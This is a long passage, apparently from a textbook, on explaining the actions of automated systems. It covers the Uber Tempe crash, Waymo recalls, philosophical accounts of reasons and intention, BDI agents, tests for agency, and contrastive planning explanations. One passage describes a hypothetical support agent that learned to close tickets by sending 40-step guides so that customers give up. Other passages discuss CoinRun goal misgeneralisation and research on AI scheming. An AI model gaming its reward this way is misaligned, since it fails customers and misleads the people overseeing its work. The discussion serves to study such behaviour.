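A rough calculation suggests that simple extrapolation from Herzberg's discarded position history would have predicted, almost four seconds before impact, that she would be in the car's lane when it arrived, whatever label the system gave her. Between 5.6 and 3.9 seconds before impact, she walked about 10 feet and reached the edge of the lane next to the car's. At that pace, she would walk another 23 feet before the car arrived, and each lane was just under 14 feet wide, so she would be in the car's lane by then. Real sensor readings are noisier than this, but there was time to spare. By a similar calculation, the car could have stopped within its normal braking limits if it had started braking about 2.2 seconds before impact.

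Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes, and to treat crossing the road away from a crosswalk as a possible goal. Uber then ran the sensor data from the crash through a version from September 2018. That version labelled Herzberg a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact, predicted that she would cross, and started braking early enough to prevent the crash.

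The simulation is decent evidence that the new system would have braked, though it was Uber's own. It doesn't show that the change to path prediction made the difference. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical report from the same investigation, mentions that the new version included other changes as well, and this time the label was also right. To find out which change mattered, Uber would have had to rerun the crash with one change at a time, much as researchers can replay a language-model agent's recorded run.

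### The braking rule

The system defined an emergency as a situation where avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², about 0.7 times the acceleration of gravity, or changing the deceleration faster than 5 m/s³ (a limit on *jerk*). In an emergency, it first suppressed braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. If the danger remained, it braked up to these limits if that would prevent the collision. If not, it sounded an alarm and slowed gradually, even if braking harder would have made the collision less severe.

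Uber told investigators that it introduced the suppression because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. The lender's cut-off involves the same kind of trade-off, but here acting too readily leads to needless hard braking. The NTSB accepted that a brief suppression might be technically reasonable in an experimental system. It was more critical of combining the suppression with a design that did not brake hard when a crash was unavoidable.

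Under the rule as the NTSB describes it, removing the suppression alone would only have started the alarm and gradual slowdown one second earlier. The car was about 22 metres from the point of impact, and at 43 mph, braking at 7 m/s², it needed about 27 metres to stop. IEEE Spectrum, by contrast, reports that the car could still have slammed on its brakes at this point and that the suppression stopped it.

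Allowing the car to brake hard just to soften the impact would have helped only if Uber had also removed the suppression. Even then, the limit on jerk would have kept the brakes from reaching 7 m/s² before impact, because at 5 m/s³ that takes 1.4 seconds from zero and only 1.2 seconds remained. The table gives rough estimates based on the recorded speeds.

| Braking rule | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
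| As it was | 39 mph |
| No suppression | 39 mph or slightly less |
| No suppression, and hard braking allowed to soften a collision | Low 30s |
| The same, with the jerk limit raised to 20 m/s³ | Low 20s |

Uber made all three changes after the crash and reported no rise in false alarms. But by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, compared with 45 mph before, so this result doesn't show that the suppression had been unnecessary at the higher speed.

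The NTSB's *Preliminary Report*, from May 2018, stated that emergency braking was "not enabled" under computer control and that the system was not designed to alert the operator. The final report corrects both points. The system could brake in an emergency if this would prevent the collision, and an alarm did sound, 0.2 seconds before impact. The final report also says the system recognized the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, not 1.3, gives the braking threshold as 7 m/s² instead of 6.5, and adds the suppression and the jerk limit. These corrections show that the system had a rule for when to brake and that this case fell outside it, whereas the preliminary account suggests that someone had simply switched emergency braking off.

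The Volvo came with its own automatic emergency braking, which Uber disabled whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the car had no way to prioritise conflicting braking commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk and found that, with its system on, the car would have avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result, and its simulations assumed perfect sensors. Thatcham Research, a British organisation, tested a real XC90 on a closed course with a crash dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed down substantially before hitting it. The evidence for this change is stronger than for any other single change, because it was tested with a physical car. After the crash, Uber moved its radars to another frequency and left Volvo's system on.

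### The operator and the company

The braking rule depended on the operator, whom Uber expected to notice a real emergency and take over. She looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up again with about one second left. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, she said she had been watching the driving system's screen and had not been using her phones. The final report compares her account with records that show a television programme streaming to her phone throughout the trip and no interaction with the screen near the time of the crash.

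The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and respond, and would "likely" have avoided her or reduced the impact. Four nights later, a police officer driving the same car could see a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet away. The officer's task was easier because he or she was driving at 5 mph and presumably knew what to look for. Still, 637 feet is a large margin, and the investigators found the streetlights bright enough.

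The operator was the only safeguard left because Uber had cut the number of people in each car from two to one in autumn 2017. It had simplified the job of recording events, and needing only one person per car allowed it to run more cars. Uber had cameras pointed at the operators but rarely checked the recordings. This operator had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and the NTSB cites research showing that people are poor at monitoring automation that seldom fails. After the crash, Uber went back to two people and installed cameras that sound a chime and notify a supervisor when the driver looks away for several seconds.

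A second employee in the passenger seat might have seen Herzberg, or might have deterred the operator from watching television. This is plausible, but it is the least certain of the counterfactuals here because nobody can rerun the evening to test it. But adding a second employee would have affected every trip the company's cars made.

### Choosing among the causes

A sceptic might object that a list this long explains nothing, because every event has countless necessary conditions. The list could also include the television programme, the invention of lidar, and the decorative brick pattern on the central reservation, which looked like a footpath. Someone who read all of it might still not know why the car didn't brake.

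The objection is right about lists, but we can choose among the components by making the question more specific. If someone asks why the car wasn't already braking two and a half seconds before impact, the answer is the labelling and the path prediction. The emergency rule is irrelevant, because the system had not yet recognised an emergency. If they ask why the car didn't brake hard at 1.2 seconds before impact, the emergency rule is most of the answer. The operator and her supervision explain why nobody overrode the software.

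The next step is to ask whether changing each candidate alone would have changed the action. By this test, the one-second suppression becomes less important, because removing it would have done little without a second change. The two changes together make up one counterfactual explanation, as changes to an applicant's income and credit history can. The disabled Volvo system becomes more important, even though it had no part in the events the software logged. In answering these questions, a closed-course test should count for more than a simulation by a company with a stake in the result, and the simulation for more than a guess about what a second employee would have done.

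Several causes will remain, and which one to cite depends on who is asking and what they can change. An engineer can rewrite the path predictor, and a state government can set conditions for tests on its roads. The NTSB names the operator's failure to monitor the road as the "probable cause". It lists Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing, followed by Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. Yet none of its six recommendations is addressed to operators. Two go to the federal road safety regulator, two to Arizona, one to an association of state vehicle administrators and one to Uber. The NTSB's job is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame, and the cause it ranked first was apparently not the most useful one to act on for that purpose.

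The ranking is also a poor guide to what the *car* did. The operator could have prevented the crash, but she wasn't the reason the software failed to brake. A short explanation of the action might go like this. The software kept changing Herzberg's label and discarding her past positions, so it didn't place her in the car's path until 1.5 seconds before impact. By the time it detected an emergency, it could no longer avoid her within its braking limits, and its rules did not allow hard braking just to soften the collision. It relied on the operator to step in, and she was looking at her phone. This explanation leaves out most of the list. A reader who wants to know why Uber had only one operator in the car can ask that next.

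### A school bus in Austin

In a more recent case, the human responded but gave the wrong answer. On 12 January 2026, an empty driverless car belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, approached a school bus that was picking up children in Austin, Texas. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out, so Texas law required traffic in both directions to stop. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), which gives preliminary findings, the Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt.

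An explanation of the car's vision model might show why the car stopped, or why it was unsure enough to ask, but not why it drove on. That seems to have depended on the assistant's answer and on a rule that let the answer determine whether the car moved. If the assistant had said "Yes", the car would presumably have stayed where it was. A rule that kept the car stationary whenever its own sensors detected a stop arm might also have worked, but the NTSB's preliminary findings don't indicate whether the sensors had detected one. Nor do they explain the assistant's mistake, which could have come from a poor video feed, a delay or carelessness, each of which would need a different remedy.

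Waymo had already tried to fix its cars' behaviour around school buses. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that the company issued a recall in December 2025, after Texas officials counted at least 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, filed with the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, describes an earlier incident in which a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then moved off before the stop arm had folded back. The recall updated the software of 3,067 cars. The January incident happened despite the recall, through a chain of events that involved a person in another state.

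A different recall, in May 2026, more clearly involved a fault in how the car responded to what it had detected. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a Waymo car on a faster road might slow down but not stop when it detected a possibly impassable flooded lane. A better flood detector would not help much if the car drove into the water after detecting it.

A company can also change a system's action before fixing its cause, as Waymo has done. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes 11 times between 1 October and 9 November 2026. The company has stopped its cars from using freeways while it works on a permanent remedy.

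## Goals and reasons

The explanation of the Tempe crash lists the parts and rules that together failed to stop the car. It includes no purpose, because the car wasn't trying to hit anyone. Most actions do have a purpose that explains them. If a driverless taxi leaves the freeway at the airport exit, the natural explanation is that it is taking a passenger to the airport, and an account of its sensors would be an odd answer to why it exited. In the 1970s, MYCIN's WHY command gave this kind of explanation by displaying the goal behind each question the program asked.

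A *goal* is an outcome that someone or something selects an action to achieve. A *reason explanation* combines a goal with the beliefs that made the action seem like a way to reach it. Philosophers developed this kind of explanation for people's actions, and their disagreements about it also matter for machines.

### Two senses of "why"

A good explanation of why a loan officer expects an applicant to default gives evidence, such as missed payments. If the officer refuses the loan, a good explanation of the refusal gives a reason to refuse, such as that the loan would probably lose money. That explanation may also mention the missed payments, but they matter here only because the lender wants to avoid losses.

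The philosopher G. E. M. Anscombe separated these two senses in *Intention* (1957) and used the second to define intentional action. On her definition, which O'Brien quotes in *Actions and questions*, an action is intentional if it makes sense to ask "Why?" about it and expect a reason for acting in reply. A person can reject the question by replying "I did not know I was doing that". The reply "For no particular reason" is an uninformative answer, but it doesn't reject the question.

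One action can have several descriptions, and a reason may explain it under only some of them. In Anscombe's best-known example, a man pumps poisoned water into a house's water supply. If he wants to kill the people inside, he moves his arm to work the pump, pumps to fill the supply, and fills the supply to poison them. Another man might know that the water is poisoned, not care, and pump because it is his job. He does everything the first man does, but poisoning the people is not part of his reason.

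Donald Davidson gave a more definite account of reasons in a 1963 paper, reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (Davidson, 2001). A *primary reason* for an action combines a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind, such as a desire, a principle or a passing whim, with a belief that this action is of that kind. In his example, Davidson flips a switch because he wants to turn on the light and believes that flipping the switch will do it. Without knowing it, he also alerts a prowler. His reason explains the flipping but not the alerting, although they are the same event.

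On this account, a prediction serves as a belief. The lender's reason for refusing consists of a belief, the 22% estimate, and a wish to make money. Importance weights explain how the model arrived at the belief. The belief can be false. A delivery robot that swerves because its vision model mistook a shadow for a child still has a reason for swerving, and in that case an explanation of the model's error is much of what people would want to know.

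Davidson's more controversial claim was that a primary reason *causes* the action. Suppose a woman visits her rich aunt in hospital. She is fond of her aunt and would also like to inherit her house. Either motive would justify the visit from her point of view, so justification can't settle which one was her reason for going. Davidson argued that her reason is the motive that caused her to go. Many philosophers of the time thought that reasons could not be causes, and *Reasons, actions, and the will* gives Davidson most of the credit for reversing that consensus. Some still disagree. *Reasons for Action* (2011) argues that Davidson's answer makes it hard to see where the agent's own reasons fit in.

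Davidson's point matters in practice for software, because a programmer can easily make a system print a goal that fits its action but did nothing to produce it.

Daniel Dennett took a different approach with the *intentional stance*. Someone playing chess against a computer can't predict its next move by studying its circuits, but can do fairly well by assuming that it wants to win, knows where the pieces are and will choose a sensible move. Dennett thought we are entitled to say that a system has beliefs and desires if treating it this way reliably predicts what it does. An investigator using his account would therefore check the predictions, rather than look for the cause of the action as Davidson's account requires.

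### How people explain what people do

The psychologist Bertram Malle studied how people explain behaviour. They explain unintended behaviour, such as tripping over a kerb, by citing ordinary causes. For intentional behaviour, Malle distinguishes three kinds of explanation. Suppose Maria cycles to work. Her *reasons* are what she acted on. They can be desires (she wants the exercise), beliefs (she thinks the trains are on strike) or *valuings*, which are likings and preferences (she prefers cycling to sitting in traffic). A *causal history of reasons* is what led her to have those reasons, such as growing up in Copenhagen. An *enabling factor* is something that made the trip possible, such as a cycle path that goes all the way.

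The lender's refusal has all three. The expected loss is a reason. If someone set the 20% cut-off years ago and nobody has looked at it since, that is causal history. The credit bureau's fast reply to the lender's query is an enabling factor. In 2017, Maartje de Graaf and Malle proposed that autonomous systems should explain themselves in these terms, because they expected people to treat such systems as acting intentionally and therefore to want the same kinds of explanation from them as from other people.

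### Programs with beliefs and desires

This proposal suits *belief-desire-intention* (BDI) agents unusually well because they store their beliefs and goals explicitly. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) describes a BDI agent's beliefs as what it knows about itself and its surroundings, its desires as its long-term goals, and its intentions as the goals it is currently pursuing. Programmers write a set of plans in advance, and the agent chooses among them according to its beliefs.

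To explain an action, the software looks through a log of the agent's past mental states and actions. The log often supports more than one explanation. *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (Sado, Loo and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a boy who opens a window. His action can be explained by saying that he believed someone was outside, or that he wanted to see who was there. The first explanation gives the belief from one of Davidson's pairs and the second gives the desire, and the listener can usually infer the one left out.

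Luckcuck and colleagues propose putting a BDI agent in charge of a robot and limiting neural networks to narrower jobs such as recognising objects. Their example is a rover that measures radiation in a nuclear waste store. It sets out for waypoint B, detects an obstacle and goes to waypoint C instead. Because all the sensor data passes through the agent, the rover could explain that it changed course because there was an obstacle on the way to B and it must not collide with obstacles. A safety inspector could also ask why the rover can't go to some point next to a waste drum. The agent would test the instruction internally, without moving the rover, and report which rule blocked it. Luckcuck and colleagues had not yet built this system.

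*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) gives a procedure that a person can follow by hand. It uses a *goal-plan tree*, which breaks a goal into smaller goals and finally into actions. At some branches the agent must do everything listed, and at others it picks one option.

In Winikoff's example, an agent wants coffee and has three ways to get it. The kitchen has free but poor coffee, and the agent needs a staff card to get it, either its own or a colleague's. Ann, a colleague, has decent free coffee in her office, but the agent can only have some if she is in. A shop sells good coffee. On this occasion, Ann is out, the agent has money, and both its own card and a colleague's are available. The agent gets its own card, goes to the kitchen and makes coffee. Someone asks why it got its own card.

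| Where the procedure looks | What it finds |
|---|---|
| Goals above the action in the tree | Desire: to get kitchen coffee |
| Conditions for the action and for the goals above it | Beliefs: I have my own card; a staff card is available |
| Other options that were unavailable | Belief: Ann is not in her office |
| Other options that were available | Valuings: I prefer my own card to a colleague's; I prefer kitchen coffee to shop coffee |

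The first step skips goals that only offer a choice, so it leaves out "to get coffee" and uses the more informative "to get kitchen coffee". If the agent had already taken other actions, the procedure would also list the conditions those actions required, except any that the agent's own earlier steps had produced. Here getting the card was the first action, so there are no such conditions to add. That leaves six factors, which is a lot for someone who asked about a staff card. A *contrastive* question, such as why the agent used its own card instead of a colleague's, reduces them to two.

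The preferences in the last row are the least reliable part of the explanation. Because the agent could have gone to the shop but chose the kitchen, the procedure infers that it preferred the kitchen. It would infer the same preference if the program had picked at random among the available options, and it would be wrong. The rich aunt example has the same problem. Winikoff's trees partly address it with a separate label for choices where the agent tries options in a fixed order. The procedure lists no preferences for those choices, but the programmer has to use the right label. Programmers can also record what the agent values about each option, so that the explanation can mention, for example, that kitchen coffee is free.

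### What users made of the explanations

The evidence that people benefit from such explanations is mixed. Luckcuck and colleagues cite two small studies, with 30 and 38 participants, in which people often preferred explanations that mentioned the goal of an action. For some actions, though, it helped to mention the conditions that made the action possible. The larger study also raises the possibility that people liked the goal-based explanations because they were longer and more detailed.

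In Winikoff's own study, participants read about a robot that makes pancakes and a search-and-rescue drone, with three scenarios for each. One group received full explanations like the one in the table, another received shorter contrastive ones, and a third received none. Winikoff excluded participants who failed attention checks or gave inconsistent answers about trust, which left 104 of 161.

Neither kind of explanation produced significantly more trust than no explanation. In two of the six scenarios, people who had read a full explanation were less confident that the system had done the right thing than people who had read none. Winikoff suspects that explanations that are too long or complex put people off.

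This result should worry anyone who wants to use explanations to build trust, but it is weaker evidence against the explanations themselves. Someone who learns a robot's reasons may disagree with them, in which case lower confidence is sensible. The study asked people how well they thought they understood the system, but didn't test whether they could predict what it would do next. Sado and colleagues cite research by Hase and Bansal that did test prediction and found that the explanations people rated as good were not necessarily the ones that helped them predict.

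### Whose goal is it?

Programmers can look up a BDI agent's goals because they wrote those goals into it. For most current AI systems, which learn their behaviour from data, "the system's goal" can mean the designer's goal, the goal in the system's instructions, or a goal the system learned in training.

Suppose a software company uses a language-model agent to answer support requests. The company wants its customers' problems solved, and a manager has told the agent to clear the backlog by noon. In training, the agent scored a point for each request that the customer did not reopen within a day, and it learned to do whatever keeps requests closed. The agent sends one customer a 40-step troubleshooting guide and closes her request. Why did it do this?

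If the agent was pursuing the company's goal, it sent the guide because the guide might solve the customer's problem. If it was following the manager's instruction, it sent the guide because this was the quickest way to get through the backlog. If it was pursuing the learned goal, it sent the guide because customers who receive 40 steps tend to give up. All three explanations fit what happened, but they lead to different predictions. Without the noon deadline, an agent that was only following the manager's instruction would spend more time on each customer. Given clear evidence that the guide could not fix this fault, an agent with the company's goal would stop sending it, while one with the learned goal would continue. The remedies also differ, since the manager can withdraw an instruction in a minute, but changing a learned goal probably means retraining the agent.

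The goal an agent learns may differ from the one its training rewarded. The standard example is CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to collect a coin. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) discusses experiments in which researchers trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right. The agent became good at the game, but when the researchers put the coin somewhere else, it ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Agents trained with the coin in varied places collected it.

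A reward is a number that the training program uses to adjust the network, making actions that led to high rewards more likely. In the original levels, an agent seeking the coin and an agent seeking the end of the level would have earned the same rewards, so the rewards could not favour one over the other. After training, the network usually stays fixed and can run without anyone calculating a reward.

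"It ran to the right because we rewarded it for getting coins" correctly describes how training caused the behaviour, but it doesn't give the agent's reason for running right. This is easy to miss because, on the training levels, treating coins as the agent's reason predicts its behaviour perfectly.

### Testing for agents and intentions

The CoinRun researchers moved the coin and found that the agent was not trying to reach it. Two groups have turned this kind of experiment into formal definitions.

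*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents, roughly, as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A *policy* is the rule that determines what a system does given what it observes. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a water pipe isn't an agent, because it would be no different if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets a price to maximise its profit is an agent, because it would set another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

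Their worked example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy. With probability p it goes where it intended, and otherwise it slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability q and on the left otherwise. If the mouse chooses right, it finds the cheese with probability

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

With p = 0.75 and q = 0.9, this is 70%, compared with 30% for choosing left. If the ice gets worse and p falls to 0.25, a mouse that chooses right will find the cheese only 30% of the time. The evidence of agency is that a mouse that has had the chance to learn about the new ice will switch to choosing left.

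A second experiment distinguishes ends from means. If the researchers change the setup so that the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, the mouse stops responding to changes in the ice. This shows that it cared about its position only as a way to reach the cheese.

Ward and colleagues define intention with a similar thought experiment. An agent intended an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome under some other action would have made the other action at least as good for the agent as the one it chose. For example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Suppose the payout is worth 100 to him and the garage 60, so that burning it gains him 40 and leaving it alone gains him nothing. If he were certain to receive the payout without a fire, leaving the garage alone would gain him 100, which is more than 40. So he intended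 to get the payout. If Alice's car were certain to be destroyed without a fire, leaving the garage alone would still gain him nothing, and he would still burn it. So he didn't intend to destroy the car, even if he knew the fire would destroy it.

The full definition allows for a set of outcomes that provide enough reason to act only when combined, as when someone gives to charity partly to help and partly for the tax deduction. It also requires that no outcome in the set be superfluous. Otherwise, Alice's car could be added to the payout and would count as intended. Counterfactual explanations must be irreducible for the same reason.

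Researchers cannot directly observe what an outcome is "worth" to an AI system, so Ward and colleagues add a behavioural test of intention, in which the researcher guarantees the outcome and checks whether the system changes what it does. They instructed GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, to make a user say "banana". When the user asked what to have for breakfast, it hinted at a long yellow fruit. When the user suggested a banana unprompted, it just agreed, but when the user suggested an apple, it kept hinting. By this test, GPT-4 intended the user to say "banana" but not "apple".

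Simpler systems show where the two tests agree and where they come apart.

| System | Change what its actions do | Guarantee the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Someone rewires the heater to cool the room. The thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold. | A second heater keeps the room warm. The thermostat leaves its own heater off. |
| Loan software with a fixed 20% cut-off | A guarantor starts covering all losses from defaults. The software still refuses an applicant at 22%. | The guarantor covers this one applicant. The software still refuses her. |
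| Route planner in a delivery van | A bridge closes and someone updates the map. The planner chooses another route. | The parcel is already in the van. The planner skips the depot. |

The thermostat fails the first test. But Kenton and colleagues point out that its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater cooled the room, so the thermostat *together with the process that created it* is an agent. They say the same about most networks trained by reinforcement learning, which would change their policy only if someone retrained them.

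On the second test, the thermostat appears to intend to warm the room, which is awkward because a thermostat isn't an agent. It passes only if a change in output counts as a change in policy, since its policy of switching on the heater below a certain temperature stays the same. But nobody can write down GPT-4's policy so neatly, and Ward and colleagues count any change in the meaning of its output as a change in policy. By that standard, the thermostat passes too. They accept that their behavioural definition covers a very broad range of systems, and consider it more appropriate for systems closer to an ideally rational agent.

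The lender passes both tests that the loan software fails. If the lender earns $25 on a repaid $100 loan, it expects to lose $2.50 by lending to the applicant with a 22% risk of default. If her default were covered, it would expect to gain $19.50, and its managers would presumably want to lend to her. "The application was refused to avoid a loss" is therefore a good reason explanation if the reason is the lender's. Software that recalculated its cut-off from current losses would come closer to having the reason itself. With losses at zero, the formula r / (r + L) gives a cut-off of 100%, and the software would approve everyone. But it would still ignore changes that the formula leaves out, such as refused applicants taking their savings to another bank.

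The planner passes both tests, as long as its map and its list of parcels are up to date. "It went to the depot to collect the parcel" is true of the planner as well as of the people who built it. If its route also goes past a school, it would still choose that route even if every other route were guaranteed to go past the school too, so it doesn't intend to pass the school.

The results also depend on which variables the researcher includes. Kenton and colleagues warn that if the model of a situation leaves out what an agent ultimately wants, their method will identify a means as the end. A researcher who recorded the lender's defaults but not its profits might conclude that the lender wants to prevent defaults as an end in itself.

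### Does talk of goals claim too much?

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares recent research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that a system's developers did not intend, with 1970s attempts to find out whether apes could master language. The paper argues that the ape researchers attributed too many human traits to the animals, relied too much on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory, and that research on scheming risks the same mistakes.

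Critics of claims that AI systems scheme raise a worry that applies to reason explanations in general. People readily see purposes in things that move, and an ingenious observer can find a goal to fit almost any sequence of actions after the fact. If "the agent wanted to reach the end of the level" only redescribes what the agent did, it explains nothing. It may also suggest a mind with experiences and a point of view, for which nobody has given any evidence.

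The best reply is that a claim about goals can be shown to be false. "It wants the coin" was a reasonable guess about the CoinRun agent, and researchers refuted it by moving the coin. The formal definitions also don't require a system to have experiences. They concern what it would do if circumstances changed, which is an ordinary engineering question.

That answers the objection that goal explanations are empty, but they can still be wrong. Ward and colleagues report a case where their own test gives the wrong result. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making C-4, an explosive. When the user made the same request and added "I already know how to make C-4", it refused. Applied mechanically, the test implies that GPT-4 had translated the text *in order that* the user would know how to make explosives, because it stopped once the user already knew. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4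 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, or that naming it shifted the balance between being helpful and avoiding harm. A control could separate the effect of naming C-4 from the effect of the user's knowledge. If GPT-4 also refused a user who said "I don't know how to make C-4", then the mention of C-4 probably changed its behaviour.

The GPT-4 evidence in that paper is a few short conversations, which is uncomfortably close to the reliance on anecdote that Summerfield and colleagues criticise. Ward and colleagues present the conversations as demonstrations, and these are better evidence that the definition can be applied than that GPT-4 had any particular intention. A later section describes some of the more systematic experiments on the goals of language-model agents.

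The CoinRun result is stronger, but people sometimes conclude too much from it. It shows that the goal of getting the coin was not enough to explain the agent's behaviour, but not that the agent represents "the end of the level" as something to reach. A habit of running right would have produced the same behaviour on those levels. Someone could test this by building a level that ends on the left.

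For some systems, citing a goal adds nothing to the explanation. "The room was below 20 degrees" explains why the thermostat switched on the heater, and "it wanted the room to be warm" would wrongly imply that it could cope with a rewired heater. For the route planner, knowing the goal helps predict what it will do. If a bridge closes, someone who knows that the planner is trying to reach a certain address by the fastest route can work out where it will go next, which they could not do from a list of its past turns.

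## Alternatives: why this action rather than another

A delivery planner that seeks the fastest route to an address may choose the bridge when the driver would have taken the tunnel. Both roads lead to the address, so the goal of reaching it can't explain why the planner chose the bridge over the tunnel. The driver needs a *contrastive explanation*, which answers a question of the form "why A rather than B?". Philosophers and psychologists call B, the thing that didn't happen, the *foil*.

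### The foil picks out the causes

An event can need different explanations depending on the alternative it is compared with. The philosopher Lipton, in *Making a Difference*, gives the example of a famine in India, which a local peasant might blame on a drought and a World Health Organization official on the government's failure to store enough food. Both can be right, because the drought explains why the famine came this year rather than in other years, and the lack of reserves may explain why it came to India rather than to other countries.

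Loan refusals work the same way. In March, after its margin fell, the lender refused the applicant whose estimated risk was 22%. She knows two people who got the loan she wanted. Ben applied the same week she did, with an estimated risk of 12%. Carla applied in February, with an estimated risk of 22%.

| Question | What differed | What was the same |
|---|---|---|
| Why refuse her rather than Ben? | Estimated risk (22% against 12%) | Cut-off (20%) |
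| Why refuse her rather than Carla? | Cut-off (20% against 23.1%) | Estimated risk (22%) |

Importance weights can help with the first question but not the second, because they can show which features account for the ten-point gap. A lender that preferred not to discuss its margin could truthfully answer her by talking about Ben. Whoever picks the foil therefore has some control over which causes get discussed.

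Lipton's rule for explaining why A happened rather than B is roughly to cite a cause of A that has no counterpart in the case of B. The philosopher David Lewis had proposed a weaker rule, which was to cite a cause of A that would not have been a cause of B. In Lewis's example, he visited Monash University in 1979 rather than Oxford because Monash invited him, and that invitation would not have caused him to go to Oxford. Lipton objects that if Oxford had invited him too, the Monash invitation would still satisfy Lewis's rule but would no longer explain the choice.

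Lipton concedes that the stricter rule works smoothly only when there are two real cases to compare. If someone asks why the mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell, there is no second thermometer in which it fell. Ideally, we would change something in the same case and see how the outcome differed. Nobody can do that with a famine, but engineers can often do it by rerunning a program, and much of the work on AI systems relies on this.

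Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) brought these ideas to AI researchers, most of whom, in Miller's view, had been relying on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation. Miller surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science and listed four findings. The first was that people ask why one thing happened instead of another. The second was that people rarely expect a complete list of causes and are used to picking out one or two. The two findings are connected because a foil shows which causes to leave out.

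Contrastive explanations are easy to confuse with counterfactual ones, which describe a change to the inputs that would have changed the outcome. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) points out that the two are harder to tell apart when only two outcomes are possible. If the lender can only lend or refuse, any change that reverses the refusal also helps to answer "why refuse rather than lend?". If the lender can also offer a smaller loan, a change that reverses the refusal might lead to either the full loan or the smaller one, and the applicant has to say which she is asking about.

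In a system with several components, the foil can also show which component to examine. *Machine Reasoning Explainability* (Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues, 2020) describes a telecoms network managed by four programs. The first predicts that signals will soon take longer than the permitted 25 milliseconds, the second finds the cause, such as a congested port, the third finds a new path through a different data centre, and the fourth plans the steps of the switch. If an engineer asks why the system moved the data centre before the router rather than after it, she needs to examine the program that planned the steps. If she asks why the system used another data centre rather than a longer path through the old one, she needs to examine the program that found the path, and its limit on path length.

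### Asking a planner "why not B?"

A planner searches for a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal. It works from a *task model*, a written description of what each action requires, what it changes and what resources it uses. Planners are convenient for contrastive questions because anyone with the task model can try out the alternative.

Fox, Long and Magazzeni (2017), in *Explainable Planning*, describe how planning software can explain why it chose one action rather than another. They warn against answers like "because it got me closer to the goal", which give the user no new information. In their method, the software follows its plan up to the point where the user would have done something else, inserts the user's action, plans again from there, and compares the costs of the two plans.

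For example, a van leaves its depot with parcels for a bakery, a school and a clinic, and does not return after its last delivery. The driving times in minutes are as follows.

| | Bakery | School | Clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depot | 10 | 15 | 20 |
| Bakery | – | 10 | 18 |
| School | 10 | – | 10 |

The planner minimises total driving time and chooses the route bakery, school, clinic, which takes 30 minutes. The clinic's manager asks why the van goes to the bakery first rather than to the clinic. If the van has to go to the clinic first, the best route is clinic, school, bakery, which takes 20 + 10 + 10 = 40 minutes. The planner therefore chose the bakery first because starting at the clinic would add 10 minutes of driving.

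The software has to plan the route again. If it had only moved the clinic to the front and left the other stops in their old order, the route would have taken 20 + 18 + 10 = 48 minutes, and her suggestion would have looked worse than it is.

She might reply that she doesn't care about total driving time. Her parcel arrives after 30 minutes on the planner's route and after 20 on hers. Fox and colleagues treat this as a separate kind of question, about a different measure of cost. The software can then confirm that her route is better by her measure and explain that the planner used a different one.

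Inserting an action can also fail to produce a real alternative, because the planner may undo it. A van told to head for the clinic could drive one street, turn round and resume the old route. Fox and colleagues suggest forbidding the planner to return to the situation where the user inserted the action, though it may still rejoin the old plan later. In that case the software can at least report how much worse the detour made the plan.

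Their worked example, with two planetary rovers, shows how much questioning a good answer can take. The planner had Rover 0 collect a rock sample while Rover 1 did everything else, and the plan took 53 time units. To answer why Rover 1 didn't take the sample, they removed that action from Rover 0's options and planned again. The new plan took 63 units, which correctly showed that the original was faster, but didn't explain why Rover 1 now did all the work. When they required Rover 0 to do something, the planner sent it on a pointless drive. When they required it to do something useful other than take the sample, the planner found no plan. The task model showed that Rover 0 couldn't reach the site of the soil sample and that only a camera on Rover 1 could take the required photograph, so the rock sample was the only useful job Rover 0 could do.

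Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, turned this into a general procedure. The software translates the user's question into a constraint, adds it to the task model, and runs the same planner again. The user compares the new plan with the original and can add further constraints until she is satisfied or decides that her own plan was better.

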